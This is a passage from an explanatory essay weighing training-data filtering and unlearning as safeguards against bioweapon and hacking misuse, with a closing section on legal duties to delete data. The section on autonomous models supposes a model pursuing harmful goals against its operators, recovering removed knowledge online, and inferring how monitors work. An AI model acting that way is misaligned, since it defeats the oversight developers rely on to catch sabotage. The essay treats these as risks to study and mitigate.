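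Some critics conclude that filtering is redundant. A model with web access can look up what it lacks, so the developer needs a safeguard that stops it from using dangerous information it finds. Any safeguard that does this should also stop the model from using dangerous information it remembers.

Defenders reply that filtering only has to make reconstruction difficult, not impossible, for people who lack the expertise to do without the model. The people who first developed these technologies had laboratories, colleagues and years to learn from failures. Filtered models have shown much less of the targeted knowledge than unfiltered ones, and the gap persisted through hundreds of millions of tokens of retraining. The argument that filtering is redundant also depends on the developer controlling the deployed model, which is not the case for open-weight models. Even for a hosted model, filtering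 is useful when another safeguard fails.

Critics of filtering have not shown that a model trained on filtered data can reconstruct a dangerous technology. But the evidence for filtering comes mostly from small models that answered without written reasoning, while frontier models have proved theorems that appeared in no text. How well filtering protects against misuse depends largely on whether an attacker mainly lacks facts or the ability to reason with them, and on how easily the attacker can check the model's suggestions.

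### A novice with an open-weight model

Filtering is most useful against someone with little training in biology. A novice doesn't know which papers to put in a prompt and can't tell a correct answer from a fluent but wrong one. A model might work out the right general approach, but the novice couldn't run the experiments needed to test its suggestions.

This protection is shrinking as models learn to do research on their own. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model with a search tool would add little, because a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. Although he can program, he says AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him tremendously. An agent could also search the literature for a novice. It is unclear how well a filtered model would do this, because the open-book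 tests included the right abstract and did not require the model to choose one.

The novice also doesn't have to do the retraining, because one skilled person can restore the missing knowledge and publish the new weights for everyone else to download. Making recovery hard enough to deter amateurs may therefore offer little protection if a single capable group is willing to do the work. GovAI notes that this kind of fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, but agents can now do more of the programming.

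Filtering protects less against hacking than against biological weapons, because a novice can try an attack on a test computer and use the model to correct any errors. Moonshot's small reduction is consistent with this, though a possible head start from the earlier Kimi K3 could also explain it. Safeguards that make a model refuse are an alternative to filtering, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when UK and US evaluators tested it.

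### An expert

An expert can supply much of what a filter removed. A virologist knows the literature, recognises a wrong answer and can test a suggestion. In the experiments with deleted algorithms, a step-by-step explanation brought unlearned models close to the original ones, and an expert can often write such an explanation. The expert may want the model for faster reasoning and analysis, which filtering is designed to preserve.

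CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic has already blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company could do this because it hosts Claude and can see how people use it. If they had used an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody would have been able to notice.

Filtering can still slow down experts working outside their specialty. A chemist, for example, may not know which biological details are missing from an answer. Controls on access to data could also help, but only if access depends on what researchers intend to do, because a virologist at a recognised institution would qualify on credentials alone, whatever their intentions.

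### A model acting on its own

A model that pursues a harmful goal without a human user does not depend on anyone asking it the right question. It can make many attempts, run code to check them and search the web for missing information. If it has unrestricted internet access, filtering its training data may only delay it until it finds the removed documents online. For this reason, Wei expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. Anthropic also tried to filter what its models could find with tools, but concluded that this did not give enough assurance against misuse.

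Filtering makes more sense when the developer also restricts the model's tools. A model in an isolated test environment can't look up a laboratory procedure or run experiments to rediscover it. It can still find flaws in the software around it, because it can examine that software directly.

Some knowledge would help a model act against its developer but matters little to most users. Wei suggested that filtering could be easier to justify for papers on *AI control*, which studies how to limit the harm from a model that may be working against its operators. These papers describe how developers monitor models and test them for sabotage. A capable model could probably guess that its developer monitors it, and perhaps guess the usual methods, but it could not deduce the threshold at which one company's monitor raises an alarm, which is arbitrary. O'Brien similarly sees a benefit in limiting models'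 knowledge of offensive hacking, because many proposed controls rely on computer security, but he expects this may be hard to do without harming their other programming skills.

### Legal duties to delete

In the European Union, people can in some circumstances require a company to erase their personal data. Unlearning began as a way to meet such requests, which have nothing to do with dangerous abilities. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the formal standard for privacy is that the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the person's data.

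Removing information from a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it. If a company deletes a patient's medical records and retrains its model without them, the new model may still correctly predict her illness from the records of similar patients.

The company could instead suppress outputs by blocking every answer that mentions the patient, which would stop the model from stating the correct guess. But her records would still have shaped the weights, and the company would have to keep her name to recognise what to block. If the law requires the company to erase her data, blocking answers about her would not meet that requirement.

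Cooper and colleagues find similar mismatches in copyright and safety, and conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose solution in any of these areas. In copyright, for example, CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse even though it was not trained on unlicensed pictures of him. A legislator who wants to prevent such drawings has to regulate what the model produces. If the objection is instead to training on unlicensed pictures, the legislator has to regulate the training data, and should not treat a drawing of Mickey as proof that a company trained on such pictures.

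A legal duty to remove "all knowledge" of a person or subject would be much harder to define than a duty to delete particular documents, since it could cover indirect traces as well as explicit statements. A company can use its records to show that it deleted the documents, but it has no comparable way to show that nothing in the remaining data implies what they said. A better model trained on the same data could also infer things that an earlier model could not.
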